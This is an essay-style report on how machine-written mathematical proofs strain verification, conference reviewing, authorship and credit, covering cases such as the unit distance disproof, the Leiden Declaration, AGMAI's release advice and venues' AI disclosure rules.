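Model checkers could reduce the number of papers that specialists have to read. Over 100 days, Kontorovich's system would write 10,000 papers, 100 of them flawed. Suppose a checker matches the rates that OSVerify achieved on research-level proofs with a weak model, flagging 58% of flawed proofs (its TNR) and 5% of correct ones (its FNR). It would flag 553 papers, including 58 of the flawed ones. Specialists could then find more than half of the flawed papers by reading under 6% of the total, and the error rate among the rest would fall from 1% to about 0.4%. With a TNR of 95%, it would fall to 0.05%. But a system that is right 99% of the time presumably makes subtler mistakes than the ones in that test, and the errors that remain would be the ones that are hardest for models to detect.

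The argument also assumes that somebody wants to use all 100 papers. A mathematician who needs one theorem has to read only the paper, or the part of it, that contains the theorem. MathHelm (2026), a forum for discussing machine-written papers, is based on this idea. Seven mathematicians founded it after OpenAI's October release, on the principle that mathematicians have "no obligation to check AI-generated papers". Anyone who reads part of a paper can post a question, a missing reference or an explanation of a single step. The Decoder reports that Tao made a similar suggestion, to have machines build libraries of rough proofs for people to refine.

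People who read selectively tend to choose the papers with the most striking theorems. If false theorems are more striking on average than true ones, more than 1% of the papers they choose will be wrong. Sharing comments helps because the second reader of a popular paper can start from what the first one found.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, are more pessimistic. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticizing and reusing it. That process depends on human attention, which is limited. They therefore describe OpenAI's 722 manuscripts as industrial pollution and expect that readers will not be able to separate good results from noise fast enough. The comparison seems too harsh for a labelled collection that people can ignore, but it fits better where someone has to deal with every paper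 that arrives.

### The load on theory conferences

A conference committee has to accept or reject every submission. STOC, a theory conference, had been receiving about 800 papers a year. For 2027 it expected 1,200 to 1,600, and perhaps many more if it didn't limit submissions. The committee set a limit of five papers per author, but STOC's public list still has 1,665 submissions. Submissions also rose by 50% at SODA, a leading conference on algorithms, and by 66% at ITCS, another theory conference.

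At three reports per paper, each of STOC's 99 committee members now has to supply about 50 reports, up from 24. If each report took as long as an average referee report for a mathematics journal, a member would need 400 to 500 hours. But members can share the work with outside reviewers and don't have to read whole papers, so in practice the committee handles the increase by finding more reviewers, giving each paper less attention, or both.

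The totals do not show how many of the extra papers are machine-written or how good they are. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, gives some idea from the 42 papers he had to review for SODA 2027. Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who favours mandatory disclosure of AI use, judged at least 12 of them low-quality and AI-heavy. Six were so obviously bad that he did not need outside reviewers. The others were harder to recognize, and one received positive scores from experts who had read the polished first pages and had not noticed that the later proofs were empty.

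SODA promises only that reviewers will read the first ten pages of a submission. This was a reasonable way to save time when a careful opening suggested that the author had taken similar care with the rest, but a language model can write a careful opening even when there is no proof.

The researchers who submitted one paper to SODA confirmed, in reply to its reviews, that they had never read it. They were testing whether a machine-written paper could get past human referees, and they planned to use the referees' comments to train their paper-writing model. The referees had worked without pay for a project they did not know about.

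This is one reviewer's account, and other members may have had quite different papers. Even if Kretschmer's 42 papers had been a random sample, a count of 12 would be compatible with a true share of about 17% to 44%. Still, his count is consistent with the overall growth in submissions. When submissions rise by half, the increase makes up a third of the new total, or 14 of 42 papers. Kretschmer suggests that machine-written papers might explain the rise. He thinks his experience reflects what earlier models could do, because SODA's deadline coincided with the public release of GPT-5.6.

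FOCS is still deciding how to respond. In a preface to *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked theorists to fill in a survey on how the conference should change.

### The technical debt of unexplained proofs

A correct proof that is hard to read creates further work, while an empty proof needs none once it is rejected. Programmers call the later work created by a shortcut "technical debt". In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Henry Cohn (2026) discusses a similar problem with machine-written proofs.

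Cohn argues that the main value of academic mathematics is understanding rather than answers. Writing up a discovery so that others can use it can take a great deal of work, and the community then needs an enormous effort to absorb it. His example of a proof that hasn't been absorbed is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of numbers satisfying a + b = c. Cohn has not studied the proof and supposes for the sake of argument that it is valid. Even so, other mathematicians have not been able to understand it fully, and it has had much less impact than such a proof should have.

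Maryna Viazovska's work had the opposite effect. She won a Fields Medal for solving a sphere-packing problem that Cohn had attempted for many years. He would have liked to solve it himself, but her solution opened up lines of work he could contribute to. Mathematicians publish lists of open problems hoping for this kind of exchange, in which the list guides the solver and the solver helps others understand the solution.

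According to Cohn, current models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions. Their proofs are often full of unnecessary complications and elaborate calculations with little motivation. He calls such proofs "math slop", though he says they may be correct and contain important new ideas. Mathematicians often write similar proofs at first, but they try to clean them up before publishing. When a machine writes the proof, someone who had no part in the discovery may have to clean it up. This work is unpleasant, and mathematicians give less credit for it than for the discovery, even when the person doing it understands the result better than the discoverer. Cohn expects this custom to change, perhaps quickly.

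If nobody needs a theorem, nobody has to clean up its proof. The problem is most serious for important theorems, whose methods other people want to learn. Tao describes problem-solving as a proxy for more valuable long-term goals. In his view, this proxy was largely accurate while proofs were scarce but has now become misaligned with those goals. A laboratory that measures its progress by the number of problems it solves has no reason to spend money on explaining the solutions.

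### Nine mathematicians and the unit distance proof

OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 shows that people can check and shorten a machine-written proof if they put in the effort. OpenAI announced that external mathematicians had checked the proof and written a companion paper. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the proof, followed by a comment from each of its nine authors.

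Erdős had conjectured that the number of unit distances among n points grows barely faster than n. The proof constructs arbitrarily large sets of points with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances, for some fixed ε > 0. The points come from a number field, which is a number system that extends the fractions. Shifting a point by an element of absolute value 1 gives another point at unit distance, so the construction needs many such elements. A lemma in the companion paper guarantees at least

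(k₁ + 1)(k₂ + 1) ⋯ (kₛ + 1) / h

of them. Each factor in the numerator comes from a prime ideal, the field's version of a prime number, and its exponent k can be any positive whole number. The class number h measures how badly unique factorization fails in the field.

The model set every exponent to 1, so each prime ideal contributed only a factor of 2. It therefore needed prime ideals above many different ordinary primes, which put more conditions on the field, and the proof had to balance the number of primes against the complexity of the field. After reading the proof, Will Sawin saw that the prime ideals above a single ordinary prime are enough if their exponents are large. The exponents can grow without changing the field, so the balancing is unnecessary. In the paper's explicit example, the number of unit distances grows at least like n to the power 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸, which is enough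 to refute the conjecture.

None of the nine says how many hours they spent. Two OpenAI researchers had asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew the relevant number theory. He writes that it did not take him long to convince himself, and he then spent a good part of a weekend on variants and improvements. Timothy Gowers says that he lacks the background for a detailed assessment, so the nine should not be counted as nine independent checks. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a similar group could have found the counterexample in about the time this one spent reading and thinking about the model's solution. If she is right, understanding the proof took about as much expert time as discovering it would have, although nobody would have known to assemble such a group without the model's claim.

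The case was unusually favourable for checking. Victor Wang notes that the complete argument takes only a few pages, and that people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer one. OpenAI's staff had already used Codex to improve the exposition of the model's original output. The problem was also famous enough to attract leading mathematicians, but most results in a release of several hundred will not be. Wood warns that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one, and that mathematicians are not prepared enough for this.

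Checking less famous results also takes many experts. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that the 30 referees for First Proof's second round gathered at Harvard to grade the answers.

### Who should pay

By custom, the author checks a proof before sending it to a referee. This is efficient, since a person who has worked on a proof for months can check a step faster than a stranger can. STOC tries to enforce the custom by capping submissions and requiring a video of an author explaining the paper. But an author who never understood the proof cannot check it easily, or perhaps at all.

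When a laboratory's model writes a proof, the laboratory is an obvious candidate to do the work of checking it and writing it up. In September 2026 the mathematician theHigherGeometer (2026) discussed on the social network Mathstodon a statement by Tristan Buckmaster about an offer to let him write the article on a machine-written proof. In theHigherGeometer's view, this would either launder the proof or leave Buckmaster with all the work of digesting it. theHigherGeometer called turning more than 100 pages of model output into a proper article "a monumental and thankless effort", and said that OpenAI's employees should do it or admit that they cannot appreciate the mathematics they are publishing. Tao was harsher on the podcast Hard Fork, where he said that AI companies treat proofs as a by-product of training that they have to get rid of, and do only "minimal cleanup" (Faisal, 2026, *Terence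 Tao Calls Big Tech's AI Math Proofs 'Toxic Waste'*).

One referee report on each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, at eight to ten hours apiece, would take roughly 5,800 to 7,200 hours. At $100 an hour, that would cost about $580,000 to $720,000, a small sum for a large laboratory. It would be harder to find enough suitable specialists, who would have to put aside their own research. Paying them directly could also weaken confidence in their verdicts, so it would be better for a journal or learned society to select them. A laboratory can reduce the need for referees by publishing fewer results or by formalizing them first, as OpenAI did for part of its October release.

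In the unit distance case, some of the cost probably fell on funders other than OpenAI. The acknowledgements in Alon and colleagues list research grants and fellowships from public agencies and private foundations, but no money from OpenAI. Wang thinks the "implicit social contract" between mathematicians and AI companies needs more attention. The model probably used ideas that number theorists had published, and he asks whether those mathematicians meant to help a company get headline results.

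Referees are the worst placed to take on the checking, because they cannot control how much work arrives and usually receive neither money nor public credit. Readers can at least choose what to read. In *ProofForum*, Marco Trombetti (2026), a mathematician at the University of Naples Federico II, proposes keeping a shared record of readers' checks. He built ProofForum with friends and colleagues as a public site where people can post machine-written proofs and others can correct them. He compares it to GitHub, where programmers share code and suggest changes. Readers could point out gaps, supply repairs, identify earlier versions of a result, or eventually certify that a proof seems correct. A theorem would gain credibility from this history rather than from the reputation of whoever ran the model.

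The site would also record failed attempts, so that several groups don't pay for the same computation. Trombetti supports formal verification but doesn't think it is enough, because students learn mathematics by reading proofs, not certificates. He calls the missing work "humanization", and thinks a mathematician who turns fifty pages of model output into a clear five-page argument has made a real intellectual contribution.

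Trombetti has himself posted several papers that claim to solve problems from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open problems in group theory. He did not check every detail, and says that this is partly the point of the experiment. This reverses the usual order, in which authors vouch for their work before others read it. That is more acceptable on a site where everyone knows the proofs are unchecked than at a conference, where reviewers have to respond. But ProofForum cannot make anyone read a proof, and a paper without comments may be correct or may have had no readers. The site's success will depend on whether mathematicians get enough credit for checking and rewriting proofs to make it worth their time. Trombetti suggests recording separately who generated a proof, who verified it and who made it understandable.

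## Authorship, responsibility and credit

When Nick Katz got stuck while refereeing the proof of Fermat's last theorem, he wrote to Andrew Wiles. Wiles had found the proof and understood it better than anyone else. It was also his job to repair it, and he received the credit once he had. Mathematicians are used to one person, or a few co-authors, doing all of this. With machine-written proofs, four parts of an author's role can come apart:

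- finding the proof, which means supplying the ideas that make it work
- understanding it well enough to explain it, answer questions about it and adapt it
- answering for its correctness, which means checking it beforehand and correcting or withdrawing it if it turns out to be wrong
- receiving credit for it

In *The Leiden Declaration*, the mathematician David Bachman points out that someone who spends years on a theorem gets no direct reward except a line on a CV. Invitations, grants, tenure and promotion depend on other people knowing whose theorem it is.

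### Three proofs without an ordinary author

Suppose a student asks a model to prove a conjecture and gets back a long paper with a Lean proof. She confirms that the code passes the kernel and that the formal statement matches the conjecture, but neither she nor anyone else understands the argument. She can still answer for the theorem, because neither check requires her to follow the proof, but not for the prose, which may contain an argument that Lean never checked. Without the Lean proof, she could only promise to take the blame for any mistake, which wouldn't help a reader find out whether there is one. She deserves some credit for choosing the question and doing the checks, but listing her as the author would suggest that she can explain the proof.

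The proof of a famous theorem can also be certified before anyone has explained it. News Made Clear's *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician’s Riemann hypothesis proof* (2026) reports that explaining the proof of the Riemann hypothesis remained a separate challenge after the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified it.

A company raises a different problem when it publishes proofs without a human author. OpenAI argued in August 2026 that claiming human authorship of its ten results would misrepresent how they were produced. Its staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and formalize the proofs, and the company accepted responsibility for their correctness. The 722 manuscripts of October also had no human authors. Most came from a single prompt, so people contributed little to those arguments beyond choosing the problem.

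In Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University, objects to OpenAI's position. He cites the rules of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which runs STOC. They require every author to be an identifiable human being, to have made a substantial intellectual contribution, and to take full responsibility for the content. Harris concludes that OpenAI will have to name human authors to publish any of the ten results in an ACM journal. But the company attributes the mathematical arguments to its system, so on a strict reading of the rules, such a paper may have no eligible author until a person adds ideas of their own.

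Harris's readers disagreed about whether to list a model as an author. One argued that holding software accountable is pointless because accountability makes no difference to it. Another wanted ACM to allow a model as co-author, with the human authors taking responsibility for everything. Listing the model would tell readers where the proof came from, but a sentence in the paper could do so just as well without suggesting that the model can answer for its work.

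A company can carry out part of an author's responsibility. OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts with the sign error within a day and repaired others. But a reader who gets stuck may have nobody to ask. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote on 7 October that humans had apparently understood almost none of the released proofs so far. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent much of her career on the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. She found OpenAI's proof of it impossible to read without AI.

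In the unit distance case, several people can explain a proof that none of them found. The nine mathematicians who wrote about it deserve credit for their exposition, and Will Sawin for his simplification. Their title, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, shows that they are discussing someone else's proof. Presenting the same text as their own discovery would have been what theHigherGeometer calls laundering.

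A clear exposition does not guarantee that a person has understood the proof. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, reports that Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and got one. One model can therefore find a proof and another can explain it, so establishing that a person understands it requires questioning that person.

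### The Leiden Declaration

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* is the most widely supported attempt so far to keep responsibility and credit with people. It grew out of a conference of about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists at Leiden University in September 2025. A working group of 16, convened by Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology, wrote it over the next eight months and published it on 2 June 2026.

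For individual mathematicians, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) contains four recommendations that bear directly on authorship:

- Human authors alone are responsible for the correctness of the arguments and results, and for complete and accurate citations.
- Credit and responsibility belong to humans and should not go to automated systems.
- Authors should describe their use of AI and other mathematical software in a separate section of the paper.
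- Authors should actively look for the sources that made a result possible, and should state in the paper if they cannot attribute it satisfactorily.

None of these explicitly requires authors to understand the proof. The student with the Lean proof could accept responsibility, disclose the model and search the literature without being able to explain any of its lemmas. The working group does value understanding and suggests that mathematical organizations might require human descriptions of the central arguments in machine-found proofs. It also asks companies that work with mathematicians to meet the standards mathematicians expect of one another.

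The International Mathematical Union (IMU), the main worldwide organization for mathematics, endorsed the declaration, and the European Mathematical Society (EMS, 2026) welcomed it as "timely and important". The declaration had more than 130 signatories when it appeared (Gizmodo, *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*) and later had 2,616. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the IMU's publishing committee, told Scientific American that it gave the community "a starting point for decision making" (*Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*). The IMU's secretary general, Christoph Sorger, did not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence.

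Some mathematicians refused to sign because they thought a system that generates a valid proof should sometimes count as its author. Harris, a member of the working group, replied that the group's insistence on human authors is a political position and does not follow from a universal concept of authorship. This seems the better defence. People could list a program as an author without contradiction, but they can decide that whoever receives the credit must also take the blame.

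Bachman thinks the declaration protects the culture of mathematics more than its values. He expects credit for human work to fade even if every model cites its sources, because mathematicians normally cite only the results they use directly. Suppose a model uses a person's theorem to prove a second theorem, and another model uses the second to prove a third. Someone who uses the third theorem then cites only that one, not the person's. This also happens with human papers, but models could produce the intermediate theorems much faster.

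Bachman also objects to the working group's suggestion that its values may be worth delaying results for. He thinks the body of proved theorems belongs to humanity, and that mathematicians may have to accept some loss of individual credit to extend it faster. But if credit gets mathematicians hired, as he says, weakening it could leave fewer people able to pose new problems or explain the machine's answers.

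In his remaining criticism, he asked in June 2026 what mathematicians should do if the shortest proof of the Riemann hypothesis were 10 billion lines long, so that nobody could read it in a lifetime. Five months later the hypothesis had a proof of about 17 million lines. The working group's suggestion about human descriptions would help if people could extract the main ideas from such a proof, but it does not cover a verified proof that nobody can describe.

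### What laboratories should publish

On 21 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but it did not release the proofs. The company said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that it was working with a new group of outside mathematicians on how to share the results. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) is based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and has nine members, including Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. OpenAI had first approached some of them about an external advisory board, but they decided to form an independent group. Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the members are unpaid and, apart from ordinary confidentiality requirements, have signed nothing that restricts what they say in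 public.

The group asked mathematicians how laboratories should release such results and received more than 600 replies. It published its advice on 29 September in AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which reports that "a clear plurality of respondents", possibly less than half, supported the advice. Anyone could use the online form, so respondents probably had strong views, and the survey asked specifically about OpenAI's announcement. The replies are therefore useful as advice but can't show what mathematicians in general think.

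AGMAI first asks laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. If a laboratory obtains a proof this way anyway, AGMAI's advice depends on whether anyone understands it. A mathematician who fully understands the proof and takes responsibility for it should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as usual. If nobody understands the proof yet, the laboratory should still release it as soon as possible, but with much more supporting material. The table compares AGMAI's main requests for such papers with OpenAI's release a week later.

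| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's release of 6 October |
|---|---|
| Search the literature and cite related ideas, even if the model rediscovered them | Doubtful: Moshkovitz found the citations in the Unique Games paper often irrelevant |
| Write each proof up as a conventional, readable paper | Largely unmet: Gasarch describes most of the papers as hard to read, even for experts |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI laboratory controls | Unmet: OpenAI used its own GitHub repository |
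| Publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, and the time and cost | Partly met: prompts and summaries for ten results, and an average computing time |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible and state the status of the rest | Partly met: about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, according to the Xena Project |
| Explain how the problems were chosen and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | Partly met: a total of about 4,000 problems attempted |

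OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the company drew on AGMAI's advice, is looking for a community-hosted repository, and will improve the citations and exposition in future releases. A week was a short time to reorganize hundreds of papers, but AGMAI had asked laboratories only to do the best they could with their models, and Fortnow's experience with Claude suggests that more readable versions were possible.

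The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) condemned the release as "a demonstration of power" and accused OpenAI of ignoring AGMAI's central premise. OpenAI did use an internal model, a practice AGMAI opposes, but it had solved more than 100 of the problems before the recommendations appeared. AGMAI also wants laboratories to publish significant results once they have them, so withholding the proofs would have gone against that recommendation and would not have undone the tests.

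The request for prompts and reasoning resembles a proposal Peter Woit made earlier in September, after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. In *A Modest Proposal*, Woit (2026) argues that anyone who uses AI agents should describe exactly how they obtained a result, as experimental scientists describe their experiments. Several readers objected that nobody asks this of people, and that a proof is no worse if a mathematician says the idea came while taking out the bins. Woit replied that he cared less about repeating the discovery than about helping mathematicians understand their new tools.

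The record also helps in deciding who deserves credit, because the finished proof does not show what the prompt contained. Someone who typed only "solve problem X" contributed little to the argument, but someone whose prompt included the key construction may have found the most important part of the proof.

AGMAI also wants laboratories to pay for the work of understanding their proofs. Existing non-profit institutions would distribute the money, so neither the laboratories nor AGMAI would choose which efforts to support.

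### Missing credit in the Yang–Mills proof

A correct proof can fail to credit people whose ideas it uses. OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists is a prominent example. Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and the proof establishes that a version without matter is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI gave its proof materials to a committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross. The committee checked the definitions and the formal statement before releasing anything.

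Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, report that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the constructed theory is Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, which OpenAI's submission passed. It also found that the earlier work on which the construction rests was "not properly credited".

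Lean could not have caught this omission, because a Lean file lists the theorems a proof uses but does not record who first had the idea for the construction. Only someone who knows the literature can tell which citations are missing. Wood had made a similar complaint about the unit distance paper. Both results attracted leading specialists, and hardly any of OpenAI's other manuscripts will get that much attention. Two cases are too few to tell how common the fault is, but they are a good reason not to rely on the citations in the others.

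The committee's decision to withhold the proof during its review was controversial. Douglas and colleagues still think a short, fixed delay is valuable, because it lets a committee publish a proof together with an account of what it establishes. But they accept that a group should not set such a policy for itself. On 25 November they released their remaining material from OpenAI, marked as unassessed, and called for an open discussion among physicists. The delay disadvantages people whose work OpenAI did not credit, since they cannot object to a paper they haven't seen.

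Credit is harder to settle when the missing source is private work. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026), Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked privately on the Navier–Stokes equations for about a year, building on research by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez Zoroa. OpenAI began its own attempt on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and its agents produced a proof within days. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck proposed leaving Alpöge off a possible joint paper because he worked at Anthropic. Buckmaster and Bubeck give different accounts of their private conversations.

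Racing to solve a problem because of a rumour is different from using somebody's unpublished ideas without credit. Juhász (2026), in *AI and Mathematics*, an essay on the blog Proofs and Prompts, insists on separating competition from attribution and the handling of confidences. He adds that people also take ideas, sometimes without realizing it, when they forget a conversation and later "rediscover" what they heard. He compares this to a model with the conversation in its training data. OpenAI denies that this happened with Navier–Stokes. Dated prompts and a record of the training data would help settle such disputes, as Woit suggests, but outsiders cannot reconstruct them from the proof.

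### Does an author have to understand the proof?

According to AGMAI, one of the most important norms in mathematics is that authors understand their argument, have checked it themselves and take full responsibility for it. The case for this norm is that a proof explains why a theorem is true, and other mathematicians use the explanation to solve further problems. If the author doesn't understand the proof, readers have to work out for themselves which assumptions matter, where the method stops working and how to repair a mistake. Henry Cohn's complaint about technical debt is based on the same view.

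Juhász, who teaches at the University of Oxford, argues against reserving mathematical problems for humans because the public has an interest in the results. He compares it to researchers objecting to an AI that could find a cure for cancer within weeks, on the grounds that what really matters is their own slow process of running experiments and gaining insight. Few patients would accept this. He argues that keeping AI away from problems that matter to the public delays a public benefit, and that it is hard to explain why the public should pay people to study problems that don't. He allows that people may still treasure human proofs as they do handcrafted objects.

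The comparison with medicine works better for some theorems than for others. A programmer can rely on a theorem that an algorithm always gives the right answer without reading the proof, just as a patient can benefit from a drug without knowing how it works. In most of pure mathematics, however, the benefit comes from people learning a method and applying it elsewhere. Juhász partly accepts this, since he has in mind a "checkable, human-readable proof" whose techniques others can study and generalize. A proof that nobody can read would provide much less of what he values.

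His argument is also about whether people should use AI to find proofs, while AGMAI's norm is about who may call themselves the author, so one can accept both. The student with the Lean proof should be free to publish it, because others may find it useful, but she should present it as a machine's proof that she has checked in certain ways. AGMAI's advice on papers that nobody understands already allows for this. A conflict remains over priorities, such as whether a laboratory should spend its next million dollars on solving more problems or on helping people understand the solutions it has.

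### Credit for the human part

In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Qi Guo (2026) of Renmin University of China proposes judging a paper's human contribution by subtracting every part that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did that part by hand. What remains might be the choice of problem, a decisive observation, a new concept or the organization of a theory. Guo also counts taking mathematical responsibility as a human contribution.

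Under this rule, Ronnie Cheng and Shurui Liu would get little credit for the counterexample Rethlas found for them. They would get more for turning it into a general method and refuting a second conjecture, if standard tools could not have done the same.

The rule has the advantage of not depending on authors' honesty. Guo doubts that anyone can reliably recognize hidden AI use from a paper's style, so he would apply the same standard to every paper. He still wants authors to disclose what the tools did, such as searching for counterexamples or repairing a proof. He would also give modest credit for a clear account of failed attempts.

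But the standard changes with every new model, so a lemma that earns its author credit in January may earn none in July for the same work. A model may also reproduce an idea only because it trained on the paper that introduced it, in which case the person who had the idea would lose credit under the rule. Evaluators could avoid this by using only models trained before the idea became public, but they would have to keep old models and run them on every paper.

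*How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) reproduces a short statement on hiring that a group of theory faculty published in November 2026. The faculty urge departments to consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, and any number of earlier ones. They also want departments to test more thoroughly how well candidates understand these works, for example in a blackboard talk or longer mathematical interviews. STOC's video rule has a similar purpose.

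Fortnow, a complexity theorist and former department chair, explains why the existing evidence is weak. Papers in theoretical computer science list their authors alphabetically, so a committee can't tell who did what. Disclosures of AI use may help now, but authors will word them carefully, and perhaps misleadingly, once jobs depend on them. Many recommendation letters also seem to be machine-written, but a conversation about a proof is harder to fake.

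Limits of this kind already exist in Europe. Huiberts writes in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that every hiring committee she has served on asked candidates for three papers, and that the main German and Dutch funding agencies also consider only a few. But only one or two of the jobs she applied for had such a limit. Unlike these limits, the American proposal exempts everything written before July 2026. The exemption favours candidates with a long record over those just starting, though departments mostly compare people at the same career stage.

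Limiting candidates to three papers helps only if somebody reads them. Referees spend an average of eight to ten hours on a paper, so reading three papers by each of five finalists would take 120 to 150 hours. Fortnow once asked candidates for a single paper and is not sure that someone read every one. Committees will probably rely more on the blackboard talk, where an hour of questions can reveal a lot.

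Such a talk tests whether candidates understand a proof, not whether they found it. Someone who had mastered three machine-written proofs could do very well. Under Guo's rule this person would deserve little credit for the theorems, but a department may still want to hire them, since people who can understand and explain such proofs are scarce. A department that also wants people who can find proofs could change an assumption during the talk and ask the candidate what still holds.

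## What conferences, journals and archives require authors to disclose

Most readers have only the paper, so they usually cannot tell that a model found the main lemma unless the authors mention it. Many venues therefore ask for an AI statement, a passage in which authors state whether and how they used AI. The rules vary so much that the same paper can comply at one conference and break the rules of another.

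### The parts of a disclosure rule

A disclosure rule has to settle five things:

- the trigger, meaning which uses of AI an author has to report
- the content, such as the name of the model or a list of the lemmas it proved
- the place, which may be a section of the paper, a footnote or a submission form
- the audience, which may be only the reviewers or anyone who opens the paper
- the consequence for an author who breaks the rule

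FOCS, the theory conference, had a fairly complete rule for its 2026 edition. FOCS told authors to report any use of AI to "generate or materially affect substantive content". They had to name the tool and indicate which parts of the paper it had produced or influenced, in a statement headed "AI Disclosure" at the end. Grammar and clarity edits to the authors' own text did not count. An author who followed the suggested format might have written:

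> AI Disclosure: We used GPT-5.5 to look for a proof of Lemma 3.2. It materially affected Sections 3 and 4. We checked every step and every reference ourselves.

Where a disclosure appears affects who sees it. FOCS hides authors' names from reviewers and tells authors to leave out the acknowledgements until later, so reviewers would not see a disclosure made there. A separate statement avoids this problem, but the committee promises to read only the abstract, the references and the first ten pages, so a reviewer may never reach a statement at the end of a long paper.

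FOCS said it would handle concerns under its own procedures and those of its publisher, the IEEE, but did not specify consequences. ITCS 2027 copied the FOCS text almost word for word and put its programme committee in charge of compliance. SODA 2027 also required disclosure. Kretschmer, who served on its committee, thought the rule looked sensible but was too vague to be very useful.

The Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing (FORC), a smaller theory conference, has a more specific rule. For 2027, it requires authors to disclose "any substantial use", which includes generating ideas, constructing or verifying mathematical arguments, drafting text and finding references. An author who asks a model to check a finished proof would have to disclose this even if the model finds nothing wrong. Under the FOCS wording, the author could reasonably leave it out, because the check did not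 affect the content. FORC also reserves the right to run submissions through AI-detection software.

The most demanding rule on what a disclosure must contain comes from cryptography. Asiacrypt's *Policy on use of AI tools by authors* tells authors to acknowledge even spell checking by generative AI. For more extensive editing, they must, to the best of their ability, describe all the AI-related edits and give the model version and prompts. This is easy enough after one conversation with a chatbot but would be much harder after a twenty-hour run by a system such as Pharos.

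### The STOC 2027 package

For 2026, STOC kept submissions confidential, hid authors' names from reviewers and told authors to follow the authorship policy of its publisher, the ACM. The 2027 committee voted to replace much of this after what it calls intense debates, and the executive committee of SIGACT, the ACM's special interest group for theory, approved the new rules. STOC describes them as experiments, which the committee adopted because it feared that it would receive too many papers to discuss properly, that more of them would be mediocre, and that speakers would be unable to answer basic questions about their own results.

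STOC requires authors to disclose "substantive use" of AI in the paper but exempts minor copy-editing of their own text. The committee also suggests that every paper include an "AI methodology" paragraph, even if the authors used no AI. Because the paragraph is optional, its absence could mean that the authors used no AI, used it only for grammar, or failed to disclose something. The committee says it allows AI because it thinks AI can help with both research and exposition, but it does not separately explain why it wants disclosure.

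**Named human authors.** Every author must be human and responsible for the submission, and reviewers see the names. The committee thinks authors should be willing to stand behind their work. Names also make it easier to find reviewers without conflicts of interest, and the other new rules would be hard to administer without them. However, naming authors removes the protection against reviewer bias that anonymity was meant to give. For example, a reviewer may be more suspicious of a student who discloses using a model than of a well-known professor who does the same.

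STOC limits each author to five papers, to keep the number of submissions low enough for proper discussion. The machine-learning conference ICLR has a much looser cap of 20 for 2027. ICLR found that fewer than 0.2% of its authors had submitted more than 20 papers the year before, and that none had more than 20 accepted. It chose a high number partly to protect junior researchers, who may not control how many papers the head of a large group signs. STOC's cap is the same for everyone, but ICLR is stricter with newcomers and allows each author only one paper on which nobody qualifies as a reviewer.

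**Public papers.** In its original call, STOC told authors to post their papers on arXiv before the deadline. Under the later rule, authors submit as usual and consent to the organizers posting the papers. The committee expects that if papers are public, authors will submit finished work instead of rushed drafts. It also wants reviewers to be able to give papers to a language model without breaching confidentiality. STOC now has a web page that links to each submission and names its authors, so anyone can look up what they disclosed.

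STOC requires a recorded talk of 20 to 30 minutes for each paper. According to its *Author Video Instructions*, the talk should explain the problem, why the results are interesting, the ideas behind the proofs and the main technical difficulties. At least one author must present it on camera. Authors may use AI to prepare slides or organize the talk, but not to generate a presenter. The talk cannot correct an error in the paper or supply a missing proof. STOC treats the paper as withdrawn if the authors do not upload a video within two weeks after the paper deadline.

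The committee wants to make sure that authors understand their results and can present them at the conference. It says that it is still judging the paper and not the video, but the instructions allow a reviewer to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. Yet reviewers don't have to watch the videos, which would take a member with about 50 assigned papers 17 to 25 hours.

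The video should deter people who have never read their own submission, like the ones Kretschmer came across at SODA. It is a weaker test of understanding than a live talk because nobody can interrupt with a question, and the presenter could rehearse a script that a model wrote. Only one author has to appear, so the video doesn't test what the others understand.

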